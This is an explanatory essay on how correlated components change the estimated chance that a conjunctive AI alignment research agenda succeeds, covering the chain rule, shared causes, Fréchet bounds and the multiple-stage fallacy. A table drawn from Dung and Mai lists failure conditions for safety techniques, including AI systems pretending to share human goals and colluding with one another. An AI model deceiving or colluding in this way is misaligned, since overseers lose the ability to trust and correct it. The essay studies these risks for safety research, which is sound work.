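# Correlated components and the multiple-stage fallacy in estimating whether a research agenda will succeed

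## Research agendas that need every component to succeed

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and above all to keep very capable systems from doing catastrophic harm. The field has no single agreed method. Its researchers work on different agendas, each of which is a line of research with an explanation of how its results would make AI safer. Some agendas study the internal workings of neural networks (the large webs of adjustable numbers that current AI systems run on), some change how those networks learn, and some are close to pure mathematics.

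Some research agendas produce useful results one at a time, while others would produce little until every component is in place. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the yearly catalogue Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes work of the first kind, in which researchers apply tools for examining a network's insides to concrete problems such as detecting hidden goals. A monitoring tool that comes out of this work is useful even if the next one fails. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, by Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, describes an agenda of the second kind. It proposes to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees through the interplay of three core components, and if any one were missing, there would be no guarantee.

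A research agenda is *conjunctive* if its main payoff requires every one of its components to succeed. The term comes from logic, where a conjunction joins statements with "and". A *component* is a part of the agenda that researchers must solve, and components that come in order are also called stages. A conjunctive agenda that fails usually leaves something other people can use, such as a theorem or a piece of software, but the probability in dispute is that of the main payoff, which is why people took up the agenda.

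An item on a researcher's list is a required component only if its failure would prevent the payoff even when everything else on the list succeeded. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, divides a goal in AI safety into six parts: what the system can do, what it must not do, which tasks people can get it to perform, how well the safe methods compete with careless ones, how confident people want to be about the other parts (verification), and how confident they want to be that the methods will carry over to more capable systems (scaling). His own goal is to build superintelligent AI agents and get their main benefits without a takeover by AI. For that goal, he holds that verification and scaling are, strictly speaking, unnecessary, because the system can be safe without anyone knowing that it is. An estimator who gave all six parts a 60% chance and multiplied would get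 4.7%, against 13% for the four parts that the goal requires. Verification still matters to Carlsmith because people find it hard to produce a property that they cannot check for. It therefore raises the chances of other parts, but it should not be multiplied in as a separate factor.

Anyone who chooses between research agendas is already comparing their chances of success, with or without numbers. The essay *The Plan*, for instance, sets out one researcher's priorities as a series of steps and gives the whole a better than even chance of working in time. If two agendas cost the same and promise the same benefit, but one has an 8% chance of success and the other 24%, the second gives a funder three times the expected benefit for the same money. Misjudging the probability by a factor of three therefore does as much damage as misjudging the budget by a factor of three.

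Probabilities for the separate components also help researchers decide what to try first and when to give up. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) proposes that when every part of a project must succeed, researchers begin with the part that yields the most information per unit of time. Suppose an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task gives a 10% chance of avoiding four hours' work, an expected saving of 24 minutes. Starting with the hard task gives a 60% chance of avoiding 30 minutes' work, an expected saving of 18 minutes, so the easy task should go first. If the hard task took only two hours, the order would reverse, because starting with the easy one would save only 12 minutes on average. Steinhardt admits that such figures are made up and that nobody can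 estimate real tasks so well.

### An invented agenda with five components

In a hypothetical example, a research agenda aims to develop a check for a dangerous property of AI systems, such as a disposition to deceive their operators. The agenda succeeds if developers run the check on their largest models and can trust the results. It has five required components, and an estimator gives each a 60% chance of success.

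| Component | What researchers must achieve | Chance judged on its own | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | An exact statement of the property to be checked | 60% | 60% |
| Evidence | A way to find signs of the property inside the network | 60% | 36% |
| Soundness | A proof or test that those signs track the property | 60% | 21.6% |
| Scaling | A method that works on the largest models | 60% | 13.0% |
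| Cost | A price low enough for developers to use the check | 60% | 7.8% |

The agenda pays off only if every row succeeds. Without the definition, nobody can tell what would count as evidence. Without the soundness test, the check might be detecting something that merely accompanies deception in the cases researchers studied. A check that works only on small models misses the systems that people worry about most, and one that doubles the cost of running a model probably won't be used.

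The estimator is mildly optimistic about each of the five components, assigning each a 60% chance of success, but multiplying these gives about a one in thirteen chance that all five succeed. Whether to believe that figure depends on what the 60%s mean.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Each 60% in the table is a *marginal probability*, the probability that a component succeeds with nothing assumed about the others. A *conditional probability* is the probability that a component succeeds given that specified others have succeeded. The *joint probability* is the probability that all the components succeed, which is what a funder wants to know about a conjunctive agenda.

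The probability that two components both succeed depends on how they are correlated, as well as on the probability of each. Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of finding a good definition and a 60% chance of finding a way to gather evidence. If the two successes are independent, the chance of both is 36%. If the chance of finding the evidence is 80% given a good definition and 30% without one, the chance of both is 48%. If the chance of finding the evidence is only 40% given a good definition, the chance of both falls to 24%.

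The calculation that always gives the right answer is the chain rule. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, under which P(B given A) is the share of the futures containing A that also contain B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

For five components the rule has five factors, each the probability that one component succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. The components can be taken in any order. Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides on engineering risk, gives the rule for two machine parts that may both have failed, and the result is the same whichever part comes first. For research, following the order of the work is usually easiest.

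If the components are independent, learning that some have succeeded doesn't change the chances of the rest. Each conditional probability then equals the marginal one, so the marginal probabilities can be multiplied in place of the conditional ones. In the invented agenda, the fifth component would still have a 60% chance after the first four succeeded. The product of the marginal probabilities is called the *independence product*, and for this agenda it is 0.6 to the fifth power, or 7.8%.

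The 7.8% figure would also be correct if each of the five 60% estimates were conditional on the success of the components before it. Their product would then be the joint probability, whether or not the components were independent. An expert asked how likely the method is to scale will probably give a conditional estimate, picturing a method that already works, since it is odd to think about scaling a method nobody has found. In the invented agenda, however, the estimates are marginal. Each is the estimated probability that researchers will solve that component, whatever happens to the others.

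Assuming independence also determines how the estimate should change as results come in. If any component fails, the chance of the payoff falls to zero. If the definition succeeds, the chance rises from 7.8% to 13%, because four factors of 0.6 remain. A funder who backs nothing below 10% would reject the agenda today but accept it once the definition had succeeded. If the components are dependent, both figures could be quite different, and so could the funder's decision.

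### Two sources of correlation

Components are correlated when success in one changes the probability of success in another. This can happen because the same facts about the world affect several components, or because the estimator is unsure which general picture of the field is right.

Engineers who study industrial accidents have long dealt with correlation in the world. Zio (2025), a lecture on dependent failures, distinguishes external events that strike several systems together, such as an earthquake or a loss of outside power, from dependence along a sequence, where one system's chance of failing depends on whether the previous one worked. Both occur in research. If neural networks store their concepts in a tidy form, then finding the evidence, testing its soundness and scaling the method all become easier. Cheaper computing helps with both scaling and cost. A fact or resource that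 affects several components is a *shared cause*. Steinhardt reports spending months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason. Dependence along a sequence appears when one result feeds the next. For example, a precise mathematical definition gives the soundness test something to prove, which a loose verbal one might not.

Components can be correlated in the estimator's beliefs even with no such mechanism. Suppose someone receives a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The tosses do not influence one another. The chance of heads on the first toss is 75%, and multiplying 75% by itself gives 56% for two heads in a row. But heads on the first toss makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed, which raises the chance of heads on the second to 83%. For someone who knows only this much, the correct probability of two heads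 is 62.5%.

The components of a research agenda can be correlated in the same way as tosses of such a coin. The five 60% estimates may all depend on an unresolved question about the whole field, such as whether alignment problems generally yield to patient work. If the definition, the evidence and the soundness test all succeeded, the estimator would have reason to think 60% had been too low from the start, and should raise the estimates for scaling and cost even if no fact about networks or prices connected the components. Separate agendas can be correlated too. The catalogue lists the same assumptions for *Inference-time* (2025), on steering a network's internal representations while it runs, and *Inoculation prompting* (2025), on a way of training against misbehaviour. These include that networks learn broadly human concepts and that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities.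 Anyone who came to doubt these assumptions would have to lower their estimates for both agendas.

Shared causes and uncertainty about the general picture often overlap as sources of correlation, since the estimator may be unsure about a shared cause. Distinguishing them is still useful because people can address them differently. A funder can act on a shared cause, for example by paying for a software tool that three components need. Uncertainty about the general picture shrinks as the estimator learns more, and two people with identical marginal probabilities may have very different amounts of it. A fact the estimator already knows produces no correlation, however many components it affects, because the marginal probabilities already account for it.

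*Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* (Pedroni and Zio, 2013) examines fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how small failures combine into a large one. It separates "objective" dependence between the events from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between the estimates of their probabilities. In a tree with six basic events, both kinds significantly changed the probability of the large failure, and objective dependence, where present, was likely to far outweigh the other. That ranking may well not carry over to alignment research. Engineers can often count past failures of pumps and valves, which limits how wrong their general picture can be, but nobody has a comparable record for unsolved research problems.

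The effect of correlation is easiest to see when any one success is enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each sufficient alone and each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, and the nine extra techniques add nothing. Correlation hurts in this case because it makes the techniques more likely to fail together, but it helps an agenda that needs every component because it makes the components more likely to succeed together. If the five components of the invented agenda either all succeeded or all failed, the probability that all succeed would be 60%.

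The chance that all five components succeed could also be lower than 7.8%. If exactly three components always succeed, perhaps because they compete for the same few researchers, each can still have a 60% chance of success, but the agenda always fails. The same five judgements therefore allow any probability from zero to 60%, and the 7.8% figure comes from assuming independence, which the estimator may never have examined. Some critics hold that such products are usually far too low, an alleged error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Others worry more that the estimate is too high because components interfere with each other or the estimator forgot to list some.

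## How shared causes change the chance that all components succeed

The five 60% estimates for the invented agenda multiply to 7.8%, but that figure is right only if no fact makes several components easier or harder at once. Suppose there is one such fact: whether researchers can describe what the parts of a neural network do in terms people understand. The estimator gives a 50% chance that they can. If they can, each of the five components has a 90% chance of success. If they can't, each has a 30% chance. In either case, the components are independent of one another.

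Judged on its own, every component still has a 60% chance, because 60% is the average of 90% and 30%. The estimator would fill in the same five figures as before, but the correct probability comes from working out each case separately and averaging the two:

P(all five succeed) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.5 × 0.590 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 29.6%

This is almost four times the product that assumes independence. The futures in which networks are explainable contribute 29.5 of the 29.6 percentage points, so the agenda's chance of success depends almost entirely on whether networks are explainable. Engineers see the same effect in accidents. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) consider a set of parts that must all fail before a system does. If a single cause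 such as a flood or a fire can disable every part, the risk of an accident can reduce to the risk of that cause. They add, citing a 1981 source, that such failures often outweigh random hardware faults.

The chain rule also gives 29.6%, and its steps show why each later component has a much better than 60% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose networks are explainable in 50 of 100 possible futures. Researchers find the definition in 45 of those 50 and in 15 of the other 50, so 45 of the 60 futures with a definition, or 75%, have explainable networks. The chance of finding the evidence in those 60 futures is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which happens to be 75% as well. Each success makes explainable networks more probable, so the next component's chance of success rises towards 90%.

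| Component | Chance that networks are explainable, given the earlier successes | Chance of this component, given the earlier successes | Joint probability so far | Independence product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Evidence | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| Soundness | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| Scaling | 96% | 88% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| Cost | 99% | 89% | 29.6% | 7.8% |

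Researchers should expect to solve three of the five components with or without the shared cause, but the shared cause makes extreme outcomes more likely. The chance that all five components fail rises from 1.0% to 8.4%, while the chance that exactly four succeed falls from 25.9% to 17.8%. This correlation matters to a funder of a conjunctive agenda, because four solved components out of five are worth little, but it wouldn't matter to someone who valued each component separately.

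A shared cause does not by itself raise the chance that all components succeed. The joint probability exceeds 7.8% here because the comparison holds each component's marginal probability at 60%. An estimator who assumed that networks are explainable would have given each component 90% and the whole agenda 59%. If the estimator then came to doubt this, they should halve the agenda's chances to 29.6%, because the doubt lowers each component's probability as well as correlating the components.

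### Strong and weak shared causes

The effect of a shared cause depends on how much it changes the components' chances of success. In the table below, the two cases stay equally likely and the marginal probabilities stay at 60%, but the gap between the cases widens.

| Chance of each component if networks are explainable | Chance of each if they are not | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
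| 60% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 70% | 50% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 40% | 16.9% |
| 90% | 30% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 50.0% |

A shared cause that raises or lowers each component's chance of success by ten percentage points adds only about two points to the chance that all of them succeed, which is less than most people's uncertainty about the marginal probabilities. For small shifts, the effect grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a cause twice as strong adds about four times as much. An estimator can therefore leave out a single weak shared cause without much harm, but leaving out a strong one makes the estimate wrong by a large factor.

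The joint probability also depends on how many components the shared cause affects. Explainable networks might not help with the definition or the price of computing. If those two components stay at an independent 60% and only the other three respond to the shared cause, the joint probability is 37.8% × 36%, or 13.6%. That is well above the 7.8% for five independent components, but less than half of the 29.6% when all five respond. The error from assuming independence also grows with the number of components. With ten components that all respond to the shared cause, the joint probability is 17.4%, about 29 times the 0.6% from assuming independence.

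In the extreme case, a shared cause determines the outcome of every component. Suppose the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The probability that 100 beans drawn from the jar are all blue is one in three. If the first bean is blue, the others are certain to be blue, so every factor in the chain rule after the first equals 1. Treating the draws as independent and multiplying their individual one in three chances would give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

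If the jar is instead huge and well mixed, with equal numbers of the three colours, each draw again has a one in three chance of being blue, but this time the tiny product is correct. The marginal probabilities are the same for both jars, so an estimator also has to know something about how the jar was filled to tell which answer is correct.

A technology's problems can share a solution even when they look separate. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters who disagree about the risk from AI, gives the example of programs that turn written descriptions into pictures. These programs learned to draw hands, birds and pleasing combinations of colours through one learning method applied to one large collection of images. A sceptic who treated these as independent problems could have argued that nobody would solve so many in one attempt. The example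 shows that this kind of dependence occurs, but not how often, because it concerns a technology that had already succeeded.

### Limits on the joint probability

Without any assumption about dependence, the marginal probabilities still confine the joint probability to a range. Ferson and colleagues credit the limits to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who published them in 1935. For n components with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

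max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The upper limit holds because all the components can succeed only if the least likely one does. The lower limit comes from the chance that at least one component fails, which can't exceed the sum of the separate chances of failure, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). The chance that all the components succeed is therefore at least 1 minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative.

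Real dependence can push the joint probability to either its upper or its lower limit. It reaches the upper limit when the components are nested, so that whenever a hard one succeeds, all the easier ones do too. If the lower limit is above zero, the joint probability reaches it when no two components ever fail together. Ferson and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping circles, one covering 29% of a square and the other 22%. The overlap, which represents both events happening, can cover anywhere from 0% to 22% of the square. If the events are independent, it covers 6.4%.

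These limits give the invented agenda its range of 0 to 60%. The range is narrower for five components that each have a 95% chance of success. Their chances of failure add up to 25%, so the joint probability must lie between 75% and 95%. The independence product, 77.4%, is therefore off by at most about 18 percentage points, however the components depend on one another.

The range is also narrow when one component is much harder than the rest. Suppose four components have a 90% chance each and the fifth has 10%. Multiplying gives 6.6%, close to the 7.8% of the invented agenda, but no correlation could raise this figure above 10%. A funder of this agenda therefore needs a good estimate for the fifth component and can largely ignore the dependence. The dependence matters much more in the invented agenda, where it decides whether the chance is nearer to one in thirteen or one in two.

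The same arithmetic gives a quick test of whether correlation matters. Positive correlation can multiply the independence product by at most 1/P, where P is the product of all the marginal probabilities except the smallest. This maximum is 1.5 for the lopsided agenda and 7.7 for the invented one. Correlation matters most when an agenda has many components, each with a middling chance of success.

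Ferson and colleagues count the idea that analysts may ignore correlations among several "pernicious" myths in risk analysis. They suggest that analysts who don't know how events depend on one another report the limits on the joint probability instead of a figure that assumes independence. If an agenda needs every component to succeed and each has a middling chance, the limits alone are too wide to guide a decision. A range of 0 to 60%, for example, would be compatible with any funding decision. An estimator can usually narrow the range by asking whether success in one component makes success in the others more or less likely.

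### Why shared causes usually raise the joint probability

An estimator often can't name a shared cause but is unsure how hard the whole field is. Suppose every component has the same chance of success, p, and the components are independent once p is known. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely, each component has a marginal probability of 1/2, and multiplying the marginal probabilities of five components gives 1/32, or 3.1%. The joint probability is the average of p⁵ over all values of p, which is 1/6, or 16.7%. The chain rule gives the same answer, with conditional probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. With ten components, the joint probability is 1/11, while the product of the marginal probabilities is 1/1024.

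This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which for chances of success takes the form:

mean of pⁿ ≥ (mean of p)ⁿ

The proof uses the curve pⁿ, which bends upwards between 0 and 1 and so never falls below its tangent at m, the mean value of p. The average height of the curve is therefore at least the average height of the tangent, which is mⁿ because the tangent is a straight line. For more than one component, the two averages are equal only if p is certain. Any uncertainty about the field's difficulty that affects all components equally therefore raises the joint probability above the product mⁿ.

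Components rarely have the same chance of success or respond to just one cause. Esary, Proschan and Walkup, mathematicians studying machine reliability at Boeing, published a more general result in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966). It is based on covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. A set of random quantities is *associated* if every two non-decreasing functions of the set have a covariance of zero or more. A function is non-decreasing if raising any of the quantities never lowers its value.

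The definition applies to research agendas in three steps. The first concerns a single quantity T, such as the amount of computing power researchers can afford. Let F and G be non-decreasing functions of T, and draw two independent values of T. F and G are both at least as high for the higher draw as for the lower one, so the difference in F times the difference in G is never negative. The average of that product is twice the covariance of F and G, so the covariance can't be negative either.

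Esary and colleagues next show that a set of independent quantities is also associated. They split the covariance into a part that remains when some of the quantities are held fixed and a part that comes from those quantities varying, and neither part can be negative. The third step follows from the definition. If the success of each component is a non-decreasing function of associated quantities, the successes are associated too, because a non-decreasing function of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), the journal paper that followed, adds that association is preserved under limits, which allows for quantities that vary continuously.

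Now let X₁ to Xₙ equal 1 for each component that succeeds and 0 for each that fails. Take X₁ as one function and the product of all the others as the second. Their covariance is zero or more, which means:

P(all succeed) ≥ P(component 1 succeeds) × P(all the others succeed)

Applying the same step to the remaining components, one at a time, shows that the joint probability is at least the independence product. For a research agenda, this holds if every component gets easier, or at least no harder, as certain independent factors improve. These factors might include how tidily networks store their concepts, how cheap computing is, how much time researchers have, and the luck of the team working on each component. If the five components each have a 60% chance, the chance that all succeed is then between 7.8% and 60%, rather than between 0 and 60%.

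The result assumes that each factor pushes all the components in the same direction. If one factor helps the soundness test but makes scaling harder, or if components compete for the same researchers, the joint probability can fall below the product of the individual probabilities. The factors must also be independent, or at least positively associated. If more research money tended to arrive when time was short, an estimator would have to check how those two effects combined before relying on the inequality.

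Huseby and Dahl's *STK3405* lecture slides from the University of Oslo prove the inequality for associated quantities anywhere between 0 and 1, so an estimator can apply it to the components' chances of success instead of the successes themselves. If improvements in the world never lower any component's chance, the average product of the chances across possible worlds is at least the product of their averages, even when the components start from different chances and respond by different amounts. The slides also prove the reverse inequality for redundant safeguards, where positive correlation lowers the chance that at least one works.

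Knowing that the correlation is positive doesn't tell an estimator how large the joint probability is, and neither does knowing how strongly each pair of components is correlated. In the model with explainable networks, any two components both succeed with probability 45%. Two other pictures of the field give the same 45% for every pair and the same 60% for every component:

| The estimator's picture of the field | Chance that all five succeed |
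|---|---|
| A 20% chance that no component can be solved, otherwise 75% for each | 19.0% |
| An even chance that networks are explainable, giving 90% for each, or not, giving 30% | 29.6% |
| A 36% chance of a breakthrough that solves every component, otherwise 37.5% for each | 36.5% |

An estimator who knew the exact correlation between each pair of components would still not know which of the three figures was right, because the answer depends on the kind of shared cause. An obstacle that could block everything still leaves five uncertain steps if it turns out not to exist, whereas a possible breakthrough would remove all five at once. An estimator who thinks the components share a cause therefore has to say what would happen to them in the best and worst cases of that cause.

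### Candidate shared causes in alignment research

Common assumptions are the most obvious candidates for shared causes. Many methods assume that networks represent concepts in a stable form, or that a network that behaves well in training will behave well elsewhere. These assumptions are hard to spot because people in a field usually agree on them. An estimator who asks five specialists about five components may get five answers that all rest on the same belief.

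The team is another shared cause. When one small group works on all the components of an agenda, its talent, judgement and funding affect all of them. If a leading researcher left or a grant programme closed, every component would be less likely to succeed. Spreading the components over several groups weakens this dependence, which would lower the chance that all of them succeed if each component's own chance stayed the same. A funder might still spread the work because specialists raise the chance of each component.

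The time available also affects every component. All of them have to be ready before developers build the systems that the agenda is meant to make safe, and nobody knows when that will be. Suppose an estimator thinks there are either five years left or twenty, and would give each component a 30% chance of success in the first case and 90% in the second. The calculation and the answer are then the same as in the explainable networks example. The deadline would have more effect on a component that takes a long time whatever happens elsewhere, such as a mathematical theory that has to mature, than on one that researchers could finish in a few months.

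AI systems that carry out research may be the broadest shared cause, since they could speed up work on every component of every agenda, but they may not help all components equally. People can easily check whether a method runs on a large model and what it costs, so AI systems could try many variants and keep the ones that work. Checking whether a definition really captures deception takes careful human judgement. Suppose there is an even chance that such systems become good at research, and that this would raise only scaling and cost, from 30% to 90% each, while the other three components stay at an independent 60%. The joint probability is then 9.7%, not far above the 7.8% that independence would give. It would approach 29.6% only if AI systems also helped with the definition, the evidence and the soundness test.

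Faster research by AI systems might also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving alignment researchers less time. Whether the net effect helps or hurts the agenda, it correlates the components if it pushes all of them the same way. The effect would extend to agendas that share no assumptions.

### Failure conditions that alignment techniques share

The field's most systematic attempt to list shared causes concerns finished techniques. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe and ask under which of seven conditions each might fail. Three of the techniques train a network on judgements of its behaviour. The judgements come from people in the first, from another AI system in the second, and from a supervisor less capable than the network in the third, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

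The other four techniques work differently. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a network's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, people break tasks into easier parts for AI systems to solve, and the systems then learn from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals.

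| Condition | Techniques that Dung and Mai mark as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Systems start early in training to pretend that they share human goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
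| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour generally | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Systems generalize from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

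Of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai mark 27 as vulnerable and three as unclear. The three techniques that learn from feedback are all vulnerable to the same five conditions, which Dung and Mai attribute to their reliance on the standard way of training AI systems. These techniques also cost developers the least. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions but are expensive. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite vulnerability, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them as layers of protection. But if an agenda needed both techniques to work, it would be more likely to succeed if they failed in the same circumstances, given the same chance of each working.

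Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the table is based on their judgement of each case. The table doesn't always match their text. In the table, they judge that neither deception nor collusion would make iterated amplification fail, but in the text they say that AI systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to either. In the text, they also describe very high capabilities as a condition for Scientist AI to fail, but they leave this open in the table.

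Even a reliable table of this kind would be only indirect evidence about the components of an unfinished agenda. Dung and Mai ask whether a technique, once in use, would keep an AI system safe, whereas someone estimating whether a conjunctive agenda will succeed wants to know whether researchers can produce the missing components at all. Collusion between AI systems, for instance, could make debate fail even after researchers had solved every problem in building it. Two techniques may therefore be certain to fail together but still pose separate research problems, one easy and one hard.

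Some of the conditions do bear on both questions. If judging work is not much easier than producing it, people will struggle to tell good research by AI systems from bad, which could affect every component that relies on such research. In the invented agenda, dangerous generalization could make both the soundness test and the scaling of the method fail, since signs that track deception in small networks might stop doing so in large ones. An estimator can treat these conditions as candidate shared causes, but needs another source for how likely each one is to cause failure. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it brings a "non-negligible" chance of failure, which could mean 5% or 95%, and the strength of a shared cause depends on that number.

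## The multiple-stage fallacy and the difficulty of conditioning on earlier successes

An estimator who gives every component its correct conditional probability doesn't need to model shared causes separately, because the chain rule already accounts for them. The best-known objection to stage-by-stage estimates, which grew out of a forecast about an American election, is that people can't produce these probabilities merely by imagining that the earlier stages succeeded.

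### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5 to the sixth power is 1.6%.

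By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied about 75%. Trump won the nomination. Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*).

The 2% estimate may not have been foolish in August, since Trump's success surprised many people, as Arbital acknowledges. Arbital's narrower criticism is that Silver's figures implied at most a 50% chance at each of the remaining two stages even if Trump had already passed four.

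The gap between 25% and 75% probably overstates that mistake. A conditional probability covers every future in which Trump passes four stages, including those where he barely passes. By March, market prices also reflected how large his victories had been and which rivals had dropped out. A perfect forecaster in August might therefore have put his conditional chance of passing the last two stages somewhat below 75%, though hardly as low as 25%.

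### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, used Silver's forecast in a Facebook post to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy consists of listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them and trusting the small result. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, and people who have learned to avoid it may find a small product especially persuasive.

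Yudkowsky mainly objects that estimators multiply marginal probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones. He suspects that Silver judged Trump's chances in the delegate count using the opinion of Trump he held in August, rather than the one he would hold after watching Trump win for months. He thinks knowing the rule isn't enough, because people change their minds too little when they only imagine a success. He adds that estimators overlook alternative routes and prefer middling probabilities. With that preference, a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely, which will tempt a sceptic who wants a low figure to add more stages.

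People's preference for middling probabilities makes conditioning harder. After several surprising successes, the correct probabilities for the remaining stages are often high, and high probabilities sound reckless. Yudkowsky calculates that the market price in March required about a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Anyone who had read about overconfidence would have hesitated to give either number without the market's support.

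### What the estimator has to imagine

Suppose that in August 2015 a forecaster considered two views of Trump. The forecaster gave a 90% chance to the view that he was a passing novelty with a 45% chance of getting through each stage, and a 10% chance to the view that he was a strong candidate with a 90% chance at each. Without conditioning on earlier successes, Trump's chance at each stage was just under 50%, which fits Silver's figures.

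To estimate Trump's chance of passing the fifth stage, the forecaster has to suppose that he has passed the first four, ask which view of him best explains that, and then judge how he would do with the delegates.

| Stage | Chance that Trump is a strong candidate, given the earlier successes | Chance of passing this stage, given the earlier successes | Joint probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
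| Free-for-all | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 18% | 53% | 26% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 31% | 59% | 15% |
| Winnowing | 47% | 66% | 10% |
| Delegate accumulation | 64% | 74% | 8% |
| Endgame | 78% | 80% | 6% |

The forecaster should start at 6%, which is low but about four times what the product of the stage probabilities would be if the stages were independent. Once Trump has passed four stages, he has a 59% chance of passing the other two. Someone could therefore have thought Trump a long shot in August and a favourite in March without making a mistake in between.

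The numbers in the table are invented, but both views had supporters at the time. *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, from the poll-analysis site Princeton Election Consortium, describes the conflict analysts faced in 2015. Polls favoured Trump, while fund-raising and the theory that party insiders choose the candidate pointed to someone else. Analysts committed to the theory found the polls hard to accept. If that explains Silver's forecast, a direct estimate based on the same theory would also have been too low.

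Updating only part of the way on earlier successes corrects only part of the error. In the example with explainable networks, the correct conditional probabilities were 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, which multiply to 29.6%. An estimator who raises each later figure only half as far above 60% as it should go would use 60%, 67.5%, 72%, 74% and 75%. The product is 16%, about twice the 7.8% that assuming independence gives, but little more than half the correct figure.

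### Why an imagined success moves beliefs too little

Yudkowsky guesses that the reason is something like hindsight bias in reverse, but he cites no experiment. One plausible reason is that people can usually see why a real success happened. Those who watch a candidate win, for example, see his crowds, his margins and his opponents' mistakes, and these change their opinion of much else. An estimator who only imagines a success has to supply the explanation, and the easiest one is luck, which would give no reason to revise the estimates for later stages.

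Yudkowsky's other example shows how much work this can involve. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance of success for cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, and had listed about 30 things that could go wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman's own figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, something unusual had probably happened, and cryonics might have become large and successful. Scientists would then be more likely to develop revival technology, and most of the other dangers would shrink too. Tracing such effects through 30 probabilities is daunting, and the commenter doubted that Kaufman had managed it, but did not conclude that his answer was badly wrong.

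### Successes as evidence for somebody else's view

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that people rarely break an outcome into stages unless someone else thinks the outcome more likely than they do. It argues that when the early stages go as the other person expected, the successes support that person's whole outlook, including the predictions about the remaining stages. The sceptic may be unable to reproduce that outlook, and so can't use it to predict the next stage, but can defer to the person who has been right.

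The post compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing. The three losses are evidence that the market judges shares better than the trader does, even though they gave the trader no information about Boeing and the reasons for each trade may have been separate.

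The same reasoning applies to a research agenda. Suppose its proponent gives every component a 90% chance and a sceptic's own analysis gives each 30%, but the sceptic allows a 10% chance that the proponent is right. Before any results, the sceptic should give the fourth component 36%. If the first three succeed, the chance that the proponent is right rises to 75%, and the sceptic's estimate for the fourth component should also rise to 75%, even if the sceptic still has no idea how anyone would solve it.

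How much early successes should raise trust depends on what people predicted and on how the successes came about. Silver named the stages in the Trump case, but he expected Trump to fail at one of them, so each stage Trump passed was evidence for the people who had expected him to pass. If a team gets through three components by fixing problems as they arise, its record is a poor reason to expect it to get a fourth right on the first attempt, and may even be a reason for doubt.

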